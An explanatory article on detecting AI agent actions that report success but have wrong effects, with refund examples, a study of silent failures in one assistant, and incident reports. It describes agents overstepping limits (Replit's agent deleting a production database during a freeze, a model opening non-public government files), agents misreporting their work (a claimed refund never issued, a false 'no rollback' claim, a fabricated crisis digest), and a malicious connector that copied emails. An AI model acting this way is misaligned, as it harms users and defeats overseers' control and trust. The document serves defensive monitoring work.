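# Alerting on high-risk AI agent actions that succeed with unexpected results

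## What an error alert sees and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, sending an email, changing a record or moving money. It chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Companies mostly monitor agents as they do other software, using programs that track error codes, response times and crashes and send an alert when one of these crosses a limit. These alerts catch actions that visibly fail, but they miss cases where an agent deletes the wrong records or pays the wrong sum and every program involved returns a success message. To catch those cases, someone has to compare what an action did with what it should have done.

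### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, explains how that text becomes an action. The model produces a structured request containing the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the requested operation, often by sending a message over the web to an outside service. The harness then adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces either another request or a final answer. A tool call is one such request together with its response, and a trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one run.

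Ordinary alerts fire at a few points along this path. The service may return an error code (in HTTP, the web's protocol, a number in the 400s or 500s). It may not reply before a deadline, which is a timeout. The harness may crash with an exception when it cannot parse a reply. A slow reply may also trigger a latency alert.

How a failure reaches the model depends on how the harness is written. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the harness mark a failed call by setting the is_error field to true, for instance when a weather service is down and returns HTTP 500. The field is optional, and the guide's example of a successful result omits it. So if a service returns HTTP 200 with an error message in the body, and the harness checks only the status code, the model receives the error as an ordinary result. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie*, a practitioner's blog post from May 2026, lists this among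 the common ways a tool reports a success that did not happen. The post gives no data, but its main argument, that telling the model to be more sceptical does little, follows from how results reach the model. The model has no evidence except what the harness passes to it.

A similar gap exists in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, an execution error is returned inside a successful protocol response, with the field isError set to true. An alert that counts only failed protocol messages will therefore miss failures that the tool detected and reported. An engineer can easily fix this by making the alert check isError, but failures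 that no field marks as an error are harder to catch.

### What a success status means

A success status signals that a service accepted or completed a request without reporting an error. The usual one is HTTP 200, named "OK", but it doesn't always mean that the requested action is complete. In *2xx Successful*, the part of the HTTP standard on success codes, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) define all these codes as meaning that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Code 201 means that the server has created something. Code 202 means that the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it, and the server may never act on it. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, when the outcome is known. Even a 200 in reply to a request for an action may carry only "the status of" that action, which may be "pending".

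None of these codes indicates whether the request was the right one, because the server has no record of what the customer asked the agent for.

Checking the format of the reply adds little. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can publish an output schema that describes the fields and data types in its results, and the harness should test each result against it. A schema can require a refund amount to be a number, but $25 and $105 both pass that check.

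An error alert can also fire for an action that succeeded. A request may take effect while the reply gets lost, so that the harness records a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response faithfully reports how the call changed the state of the world, and argues that many real tools are not atomic. In the paper's simulator, agents had to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message despite injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts. At the highest fault level, 72% of runs left duplicate effects when agents retried failed calls without checking the state first, against 20% when the harness checked the state before allowing a retry. Each figure rests on 25 runs, and the fault rates were chosen for the experiment, so the results don't indicate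 how often this happens in a real company. They do show that a program can cause damage by automatically retrying after an error alert.

The opposite case is a silent failure, in which something goes wrong but no alert fires because there is no error signal to act on. Researchers define the term differently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses it for a response that has a success status but does not answer the request, such as a search that ignores one of its filters or a total that stops at a cap. *ToolGate* (2026) includes a 200 response with an empty list of results, although an empty list is sometimes correct. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term for an action that takes effect but differs from its target. The first two definitions concern what the tool returned, while the third concerns what the action did.

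### One refund, three mismatches

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles returns. A customer buys an $80 coat and a $25 scarf in a single $105 charge, then sends back the scarf. The shop's returns system records that the scarf has arrived and that the shop owes her $25. The shop takes payments through Stripe, whose documentation describes what happens to a refund after the request. In each of the following cases, the agent's refund request returns HTTP 200.

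**The tool's answer is wrong.** The agent requests a $25 refund through the shop's refund tool, a few lines of code around Stripe's service. The tool receives a 200 response from Stripe and returns "refund issued" to the model, and the agent passes this on to the customer. But the shop's Stripe balance is too low to cover the refund. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe then holds a card refund as pending until the shop adds money, and the refund fails if it stays pending for too long. Nobody adds money, so the refund never posts. Stripe's reply was accurate, with fields for the refund's status and the reason it was pending, but the shop's tool dropped both fields.

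**The agent's claim is wrong.** The agent looks up the order, gets a 200 response with the correct order record, and tells the customer it has refunded $25, but it never requested a refund. Every tool response in the trace is accurate, so the false statement appears only in the agent's message.

The customer reads the same sentence in both cases, and each time it is a false success, a claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows it was not completed. The shop must fix its refund tool in the first case, where even a perfectly honest agent would have misinformed the customer, but the tools need no repair in the second.

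**The action was wrong.** The agent requests a refund and gives the charge's identifier but no amount. Stripe's *Create a refund* lists the amount as optional, and a request without one refunds the whole charge. Stripe refunds $105, and its response shows that amount with the status "succeeded". The agent correctly tells the customer that $105 is on its way, but the shop has lost $80. Stripe would have raised an error if the charge had already been refunded, the amount had exceeded what was left of it, or the identifier had been invalid. It raised none because the request was valid.

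### Writing down the expected result

An expected-result check is a test of whether the outcome of an action has the properties it should have. The most direct way to build one is to write postconditions, statements that must be true after an action has been carried out correctly. Mansoor and colleagues treat the full set as a single yes-or-no function of the resulting state, *C(S′)*, which equals 1 only if all the expected effects are there, fully and correctly. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists the fields that such a test can read. For the scarf, the postconditions could be these:

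- *Amount:* the refund's amount is 2500, since Stripe counts in cents.
- *Number of records changed:* since the task began, the agent's account has created exactly one refund, and the coat is still paid for.
- *Recipient:* the refund belongs to the charge for this customer's order. Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method, so the right charge also fixes the right card.
- *Resulting state:* the refund's status is "succeeded", and not "pending", "requires_action", "failed" or "canceled".
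- *Timing:* the refund leaves the pending state within two days, a limit the shop sets for itself, and Stripe sends no notice of failure in the 30 days that a bank may take to return the money.

Applied to the three cases, they give the following results.

| Postcondition | Refund queued, never posted (wrong tool answer) | Refund claimed, never requested (wrong claim) | Whole order refunded (wrong action) |
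|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | passes | no refund to read | **fails**: $105 |
| Number of records changed | passes | **fails**: no refund exists | **fails**: the coat is no longer paid for |
| Recipient | passes | no refund to read | passes |
| Resulting state | unknown: still pending | no refund to read | passes |
| Timing | **fails** after two days | no refund to read | passes |

The recipient test catches none of the three. It is meant to catch a refund on another customer's order. The count of refunds would also catch the duplicate payment that results when a reply is lost and the agent retries without checking whether the first refund went through.

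Mansoor and colleagues let their checks return true, false or unknown, because many databases take a while to show a change, and a check that runs too early would report a delay as a failure. A result that is still unknown at the time limit becomes false. They also warn against testing only that a record exists, because the pending refund and the refund of $105 would both pass that test.

Whether these tests catch anything depends on where the expected amount comes from and what triggers the check. In an invoice task, Mansoor and colleagues compare the amount in the resulting record with the amount in the agent's own request. This catches a tool that wrote the wrong amount, but not an agent that requested the wrong amount. For the scarf, the expected $25 has to come from the returns system, which the agent did not write. A harness that runs its checks only after refund calls will miss the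 agent that claimed a refund without making a call, so the claim or the end of the task has to trigger the check in that case. The procedure that Mansoor and colleagues print has a similar gap because it reads the state only after an ambiguous response and accepts any response marked as a success without further checks.

Some of the tests can run before the action. For example, the harness can check the requested amount against the returns system before it sends the refund. *Look Before You Leap* argues for such checks because later ones take a lot of resources and easily miss damage in places they do not cover. However, its method assumes that the software carries out the action faithfully. That assumption does not hold for the pending refund, which can be detected only by checking the state afterwards.

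### Which actions are worth checking

Mansoor and colleagues point out that no system can infer postconditions from the tool call alone, so someone who knows the business has to write them for each task, and each check adds at least one more query. Few companies will do this for every call an agent makes. High-risk actions are the sensible place to start. These are tool calls whose harm would be large or hard to undo, such as deletions, payments, permission changes and reads of private records.

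Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, gives three factors for deciding how much detection an agent needs. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to personal or financial data ranks high, while scheduling and summarising rank low. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure afterwards, and the report lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and combines tools freely and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow.

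An action can be high-risk on one factor and low-risk on another. Reading a medical file has high stakes, but it changes nothing in the database, so there is nothing to reverse and no altered record for a postcondition to test. The $105 refund is a modest sum, but there is little time to undo it, because Stripe allows some card refunds to be canceled only for a brief period, and only by hand through its website. A check on the amount might save the $80 if it runs within seconds, but in a weekly audit it would only record the loss. Affordances are a property of the agent rather than of any single action, and they determine how many high-risk actions it can take. If the shop's agent can refund only items listed in the returns system, the wrong action in the example is impossible and needs no alert.

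Partnership on AI adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor will either overwhelm the people who watch it or miss critical failures. Ten months later, Srikumar, the report's first listed author, and Nguyen wrote in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale does not yet exist.

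### Measuring a detector

A flag is a mark that a detector puts on an event, such as a refund whose amount looks wrong. An alert is a flag sent to a person or program that must respond. A detector that flags thousands of events in a log nobody opens has not alerted anyone.

Recall is the share of bad events that the detector flags. On the three refunds above, an alert on error codes has a recall of zero. A detector that flags every refund has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-positive rate, the share of good events that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are bad. It matters most to the person on call, because it determines how often an interruption is worthwhile. Precision depends on the detector and on prevalence, the share of all events that are bad. When bad refunds are rare, even a detector that seldom flags a good one can produce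 mostly false alarms.

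## Eight weeks of silent failures in one personal assistant

Wei Wu's personal assistant has produced real failures of all three kinds illustrated by the invented refunds. The assistant is an agent system that uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and has operated continuously since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as watching for new research papers, calls language models from eight providers, and sends results to people over WhatsApp and Discord. In a June 2026 study, Wu analyses 22 incidents from eight weeks of operation.

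By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, each of which runs a small piece of code and compares the output with the correct one. It also had 827 governance checks, which test whether the system still obeys rules that Wu has written down, for instance that a model never receives more than 12 tools. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents, partly because Wu included an incident only if something had gone wrong while the automated indicators showed no problem. For the same reason, the study can't show how many failures the tests prevented.

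Wu defines a silent failure as any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, so an alert that gives no usable cause also counts. The 22 incidents contain at least 28 silent failures by this definition.

### Five ways to lose an error

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by the mechanism that hid the error. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped sort them, run the system, and write the incident reports and the study. Nobody independent repeated the sorting, so the classes are more useful for describing the failures than for counting them.

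The largest class, with eight incidents, is *operational omission and forensic blind spots*. In these incidents, either the code is correct but someone skipped a step in running it, or the tools for diagnosing a fault are themselves faulty. Wu describes one case in *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026). A new daily analysis job had passed its tests and was listed as enabled, but nobody had added it to the machine's schedule. It missed two start times, and a user noticed after 48 hours. A job that never starts writes no log, so an alert on logged errors could not detect the failure.

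*Environment and platform quirks* make code behave differently on the live machine than it did in testing. In one such incident, which Wu described in April, three scheduled jobs ran without their settings because the commands that started them lacked a short prefix. The assistant then addressed its WhatsApp notifications to a placeholder phone number, and no errors appeared in the logs. All 692 tests that existed at the time passed. The notifications failed for three days before a user asked where they were.

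*Design-assumption mismatches* arise when code relies on something that is only usually true. One program read a model's output by line number, taking the title from one line and the summary from the next. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and people received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. Tests tend to miss such faults because whoever writes them makes the same assumption. In a related incident, 12 tests passed on headings in a format that the live system never produced.

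In *error swallowing and dilution*, a program detects an error, but other programs lose it before it reaches a person. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply included the cause, but three programs in succession each passed on a shorter version of the error, and the alert that reached the user contained nothing to act on.

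The fifth class, *chained hallucination and fabrication*, occurs only in systems with a language model. It happens when traces of an error reach the model, which turns them into plausible text.

Wu expects these mechanisms to appear in other long-running agent systems but does not claim that their frequencies will carry over, since those come from one assistant on one operating system. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers seven agent frameworks, though only on two sets of security tasks, and reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces. Silent failures therefore also occur outside Wu's assistant, but that study uses its own classification and does not test Wu's.

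### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

The clearest fabrication came from a job that runs at night and looks for connections among about 290 saved notes. In a first round of calls, a model extracts noteworthy points from the notes. A later call combines these points into a digest for the user. One night it went as follows:

1. A saved web page contained a lone surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a single character and is invalid by itself. The program that was writing the request to the model crashed on it halfway through.
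2. The truncated request went out anyway. The adapter, a program that passes requests on to the model providers, rejected it with HTTP 400, the code for a malformed request.
3. The script for this step printed the error on its standard output, the channel for results, instead of the separate channel for diagnostics. The calling program collected whatever appeared there, so the store of extracted points filled up with the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
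4. The harness passed this text to the model with an instruction to find signals that cut across different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis. The adapter's response in step 2 was accurate, and an alert on error codes could have fired there, but after step 3 there was no error code left to count. The harness was then presenting errors as findings, so the tool's answer was wrong, as it was when the refund tool dropped Stripe's "pending" status. The agent's claim was also wrong, since nothing in the notes supported a crisis and the stored text was recognisably a list of error messages. Wu made several repairs, including to the handling of odd characters and the instructions to the model, but the most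 important was a single redirection that sent diagnostics to the proper channel.

Wu found the same structure in nearly every incident: a *trigger* starts the failure, an *amplifier* spreads it, and a *concealer* hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger, the shared output channel was the amplifier, and the model's fluent text was the concealer. The distinction matters for repairs because a system that reads the web will always encounter another malformed character, while its own code contains a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. According to Wu, every failure that came back had been repaired only at the trigger. For example, Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automatic editing tool made the same omission in eight others. A guard that let jobs continue after an error then skipped the new validation step in all eight, and the tests still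 passed.

The agent's claim can also be wrong when no tool is faulty. In another incident, the assistant's software had saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to give a background program access to the whole disk. Doing so would have been a high-risk permission change.

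Ordinary code can also fabricate output. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a backup script sent out leftover section headings as the review, and always recorded that the model had written it. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Gray failure and fluent text

Engineers who run large cloud services named part of this problem before language models were widely used. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. A typical monitor checks for a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the part of a program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends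 heartbeats keeps working, customers get no service and the monitor detects no fault.

| | Monitor reports health | Monitor reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Application works** | no failure, or one too small to notice | early warning or false alarm |
| **Application suffers** | gray failure | ordinary outage, which triggers recovery |

In one Azure case, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. Their heartbeats still reached the monitor by a different route, through the host computer, so no recovery began until a customer reported the problem. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health at once and measuring something close to what applications experience, for instance by sending test messages between servers.

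Wu calls the Hugging Face pattern "fail-plausible" and presents it as a more severe form of gray failure. It may fall outside the definition, because a gray failure requires that the user notice trouble. A customer whose machine loses its network connection notices quickly, but the reader of the Hugging Face digest received a well-written message of the usual kind. Neither the reader nor the monitor would have reported a problem, so the case belongs in the top left cell of the table. Measuring the user's experience, the standard remedy for gray failure, does not help when the user is satisfied with a false answer. A check has to compare the text with its sources, for example by requiring that every event in the digest appear in at least one of the notes.

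Models that read tool results have a similar weakness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, but they did so in only 58.8% of the 374 trials where a tool returned a plausible wrong value. In the rest of those 374 trials, they used the wrong value or reported it as if it were fine. The text in the Hugging Face case was an explicit error, but the model received it as material to interpret, not as the response to a call it had just made.

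Faulty output from scientific tools can also lead to confident statements. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, using 198 candidate test cases, and describes how incomplete or altered outputs turn into scientific claims. The audit shows that this happens in tools unrelated to Wu's, but its proportions do not estimate how often, because a language model helped generate the test cases.

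### Checks that could not fail

For months, 67 of Wu's governance checks tested nothing. Each check is a short piece of code in a configuration file. The program that runs the checks looked for this code under one field name, but these 67 had it under another. The program therefore ran an empty instruction, which produced no error, and recorded a pass. The 67 checks covered 21 rules and made up about one in twelve of the 827 checks the system had by the end of the study.

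A separate bug made the summary count only checks with the status "fail" and leave out those that had crashed, which had the status "error". As a result, a set of broken checks produced a report that all rules held.

An expected-result check on a refund could break in the same way. Suppose it compares a field named "amount" with the sum in the returns system and skips any record without that field. If a programmer renames the field in the shop's refund tool, every refund will pass, including the one for $105.

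As a remedy, whenever Wu adds a check, someone deliberately introduces the violation it should catch, confirms that the check fires, and then undoes the violation. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way, after planting a violation of a new rule and seeing the check pass anyway. These tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. The shop could test its refund check by refunding $105 for the $25 scarf in a test account and seeing whether a flag appears.

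It should also check whether the alert arrives. Three safeguards failed during an outage of the gateway, the program that carries the assistant's messages. A quiet-hours filter blocked both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program logged a warning but didn't send it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked.

Wu also deliberately sabotaged the live code in 16 planned tests. Ten repeated past incidents, and six probed suspected gaps in the checks. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added new checks in response to the gaps. The result is therefore evidence only that the checks work on faults somebody thought to plant.

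### How long the silence lasted and who ended it

The silences lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The 13-hour case is the clearest example of an action that worked as requested but should not have been taken. After finishing a task, the agent saved a note about it in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The agent used this as a scratch file, but the software around it treats any text in the file as an instruction to answer with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention. The gateway removes this acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so every reply to the user was blank for 13 hours. The write had succeeded, and a postcondition requiring the file to contain the note would have passed. Wu fixed the problem by blocking the agent's ordinary file tools from writing to files with a special meaning.

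The 60-day case was a failing backup to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before the operating system's log showed that macOS was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. The same restriction had affected the diagnostic programs, and their empty output was recorded as normal during the diagnosis. A check that cannot read the state it tests needs to return "unknown", as the postconditions of Mansoor and colleagues do, since an empty result may mean either that there is nothing to find or that the check was denied access. The 60 days also include time spent on diagnosis as well as time before anyone noticed the problem, which complicates Wu's measure.

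Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed depended on where the fault was, not on how complicated the code was. Tests and the next run of a job soon exposed faults in the code. Faults in schedules, operating-system permissions and the monitoring programs went unnoticed much longer because no tests covered them. Wu estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times longer to detect than to repair, and recommends that operators publish their detection times alongside the usual repair times.

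For payments, the damage depends largely on how long detection takes. If an agent overpays ten customers a day by $80 each, the shop loses about $430 in 13 hours and $48,000 in 60 days, even if the repair takes five minutes. Wu's figures probably understate the problem, because they exclude failures still undiscovered when the study ended.

A person found about 70% of the silent failures, either by reading the assistant's output or by noticing that an expected message hadn't come. One investigation began with the remark "this digest looks shallow". Unit tests caught almost none of the failures, because of how Wu chose the incidents. Wu also reads the output with unusual care, and says the 70% should not be taken as typical. Still, reading the output for half an hour a week continued to find more than the automated checks did.

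A shop that issues thousands of refunds cannot rely on a person to read every message. Wu tried to automate part of the reading with an LLM judge, a language model that reviews the previous day's output. The judge found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs. It also reported that a complete message had been cut off, because it received only a sample of the text.

### Rules written from past incidents

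Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place before each incident could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would prevent a repeat. The earlier checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning in two. The later checks would have prevented a repeat, fully or at least by half, in 13 cases (87%).

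Neither figure measures how well the checks work in general. The zero is largely a result of how the incidents were selected, and the 87% is the operators' own score for checks they designed after seeing those incidents. According to Wu, no existing check covered the kind of fault that occurred in 12 of the 15 missed cases, so running the existing checks more often or more strictly would have made no difference.

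The same limit applies to expected-result rules that a company writes after each incident. Such rules can catch most repeats of past failures but very few new ones. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) turned Wu's five classes into test faults, and its detector's recall fell to 46% on faults outside the kinds of rule it had learned.

A rule can cover more failures if it is based on the purpose of the action instead of the cause of the last failure. After the April notification failure, Wu could have required the missing prefix in every scheduled command, but that rule would catch only the same mistake. A rule that every job due today must deliver a message to the user would also have caught the analysis job that nobody had scheduled. Wu distinguishes checks on whether a setting exists, whether it works on the live machine, and whether the intended effect occurred. Only a check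 on the effect can cover causes that nobody has thought of, but it often needs confirmation from outside the system, such as proof that the user received the message. It also has to test the right effect, since the Hugging Face digest would have passed a test of delivery.

Every new check also adds code that can fail. To prevent another unscheduled job, Wu built a program that compares the list of jobs with the machine's schedule and adds whatever is missing. The list and the schedule recorded one job differently, so the program added a duplicate entry three times, each time during a routine audit. Wu now lets audits report differences but not change anything. The public software package *openclaw-ontology-engine* contains the program that runs Wu's checks, so other developers can test it on their own systems and with their own rules.

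## Three sensitive actions that succeeded: a deleted database, copied emails and opened files

Most of the failures in Wu's assistant left its users with a missing, blank or false message. The stakes were higher in three public incidents from 2025 and 2026, in which software carried out sensitive actions. A coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database, an email connector sent copies of its users' messages to a stranger, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

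An expected-result check could have exposed each of these three actions. The checks proposed here are illustrations written with hindsight, not proposals from the companies or investigators, and nobody has run them on the systems involved. As with the rules Wu wrote after each failure, catching a known incident proves little, so it is more useful to test how much legitimate work each check would also flag.

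### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building an application on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain language. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure meant to prevent changes to production systems, the ones real users depend on. According to SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

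The news reports do not include the database's response to the agent. Since the data was gone, the database must have carried out the command, and there was no reason for an error because the account had the right to delete records. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss himself on the ninth day of the project. In his post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he places the deletion after a full day's work on the previous day, so he probably learned of it within about a day. The reports do not explain what first made him look.

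Most of the evidence is Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers to his questions, so AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), an archived article from The Register, presents the deletion as his claim. There is little doubt that it happened, however, because Replit's chief executive apologised.

The agent's answers are less reliable. It admitted running commands without authorisation, which fits the missing data, but it also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Vanlightly recounts in a blog post that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes. The agent also said that it had "panicked", but that is only text a model produced when asked for an explanation, and it does not establish why the agent ran the commands.

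The deletion was an action that worked and should not have been taken. The statement about the rollback was a wrong claim by the agent, as were the invented reports that Lemkin complained of. Postconditions for the deletion need to cover only the action, and two would do:

- *Freeze:* between the start and the end of a declared freeze, the agent's account makes no change to production.
- *Bound:* at any other time, the agent's account removes at most 100 rows from production in one task, unless someone has declared a larger deletion in advance.

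The freeze rule would have flagged the first deleted row. Even without a freeze, the limit would have flagged the deletion, because if each executive and company had one row, the database held at least 2,390 records, about 24 times the limit.

Both rules depend on counting deleted rows correctly. The check has to count the rows removed, not the change in table size, because an agent that deletes 2,000 real records and adds 2,000 invented ones leaves the size unchanged. Lemkin did accuse the agent of fabricating user data. The limit has to apply to the whole task, since an agent that removes 50 rows in each of 48 calls never exceeds 100 in any one call. Some database commands remove an entire table at once without recording a deletion for each row, so the check must count every row the table held.

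The freeze rule also works only if software can read the freeze. Lemkin's freeze did not stop the agent's account from deleting the database, so no working control in the database enforced it. If someone records the freeze's start and end times where the harness can read them, the harness can refuse the command instead of reporting it afterwards. Refusing the command is better than relying on a rollback, which discards everything that changed after the chosen checkpoint. A shop that noticed such a deletion a week late would have to lose a week of orders or restore them by hand.

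A planned bulk purge would exceed the limit. Suppose a shop's privacy policy requires it to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for five years, and an agent deletes 40,000 rows to comply. The check would flag the purge because it is 400 times the limit, even though every deletion was correct. Raising the limit to 40,000 would prevent the false alarm, but it would also allow a deletion more than 16 times the size of Lemkin's.

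A change window, which declares in advance what may change and when, solves this more precisely. For the purge, it could allow the agent's account to delete rows from the customer table with no activity in the past five years, between 02:00 and 04:00 on Sunday, with an expected total of 39,500 to 40,500. The shop gets that range by counting the matching rows the day before. Within the window, the check compares each deleted row with the condition. It passes the 40,000 old accounts and flags the deletion of a dozen recent customers, which the original limit of 100 would have missed.

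The freeze rule produces false alarms if it covers too many accounts. Customers keep registering during a code freeze, and the application writes a new record for each one. The rule should therefore cover the agent's account but not the application's. An urgent security repair may also require a change during a freeze, in which case a named person can allow changes to one table for, say, 30 minutes.

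### Emails with an extra recipient

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. Its connector, available on the code-sharing site GitHub, lets AI assistants send email through the service using the Model Context Protocol. In September 2025 a developer called "phanpak" published a copy under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public collection of software packages. Koi Security, which exposed the copy, found that versions up to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), blind-copied every email to an address outside the sender's company, hidden from the other recipients.

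When an agent asked the connector to send a message to certain people, the connector sent it to them and to the stranger. The published accounts mention no error, and there was no obvious cause for one, because blind copies are an ordinary feature of email and Postmark had received a valid request. The accounts describe the copying as secret, so the connector's reply to the agent presumably left out the additional recipient, which would make the reply inaccurate.

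The sources disagree about whether the model or the connector's code added the outside address, which matters for detection. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the added line as telling agents to copy the address. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes a line in the connector that copied its publisher on every message, and most other accounts agree. If the code added the address after the model had produced its request, the address never appeared in the trace. Koi complains that AI assistants send such messages without asking questions, but in that case the model had no evidence of the extra recipient, so stricter checks by the model would not have caught it.

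The accounts do not mention any sender or recipient noticing the copied emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports that the connector was flagged by Koi's risk engine, a program that looks for suspicious behaviour in software packages. The accounts do not give the date of the flag. A public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed.

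ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Some warnings suggest a longer deception, such as Koi's description of users who came to trust the tool over its first 15 or so versions. The number of stolen messages is uncertain. Expert Insights gives Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 exposed emails and adds that the true figure may be lower. The estimate rests on about 1,500 downloads a week, and a download does not show that anyone used the package to send email.

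Idan Dardikman, Koi's co-founder, says in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that connectors of this kind bypass email gateways and the programs that stop confidential data from leaving a company. This is probably because the connector sends each message directly to Postmark instead of through the company's own mail server, where such programs usually run.

The mail provider's log would show the difference. Let *R* be the set of recipients in the agent's request, which the harness records before it calls the connector, and let *L* be the set of recipients in Postmark's log for the same message. The check requires *L = R*. An address in *L* but not in *R* means someone received a message they shouldn't have, and an address in *R* but not in *L* means an intended recipient was left out. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16*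 (2025) advised users to search their email logs for blind copies to the reported domain. The proposed check is similar but doesn't require knowing the thief's address beforehand.

The harness has to match each request to its entry in Postmark's log, and also find a request from the agent for every message that Postmark sent from the account. If it looks up only the message identifier that the connector returned, a malicious connector can send a separate email to the thief and return the identifier of the email the agent requested. Checking in both directions would still miss a connector that transmitted the text directly to the thief's server, because Postmark would have no record of that. Only a log of the connector's network traffic could reveal it.

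A check that runs afterwards limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. If a company's agent sends 200 emails a day, an hourly comparison would detect the copying after about eight messages, whereas 1,800 would have been sent in the nine days before the public record appeared. The company can do better by testing each update of the connector on a message to one of its own addresses before using it for real correspondence. Version 1.0.16 would have failed this test because it copied every email.

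The rule *L = R* is useless as it stands if a company blind-copies every outgoing email to a compliance archive, as some do to keep a record of all business correspondence. Technically, the malicious connector did the same thing, so the check would flag all 200 emails a day, and whoever received the alerts would soon turn it off.

The company can declare the archive as an expected recipient. If *A* is the set of declared archive addresses, the rule becomes *L = R ∪ A*, so the log must contain all the requested recipients and archive addresses, and no others. The rule also flags a message that failed to reach the archive. *A* should contain full addresses, because if it allowed any address at the archive provider's domain, the provider's other customers could receive copies unnoticed.

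The person responsible for the archive should write this list rather than compile it from the log. A company that began with version 1.0.16 would find both the thief's address and the archive's on every message it had sent through the connector, and could easily conclude that they both belonged there.

Group addresses cause more ordinary false alarms. An agent may write to a sales team's shared address, and the company's software replaces it with six people's addresses before the message reaches the provider. The harness can look up the group's members in the staff directory and substitute their addresses before making the comparison. It must not ignore extra addresses on group emails, because the stranger's address would be one of them.

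### Files opened in search of a statistic

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a website with statistics about the scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was in internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, according to a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

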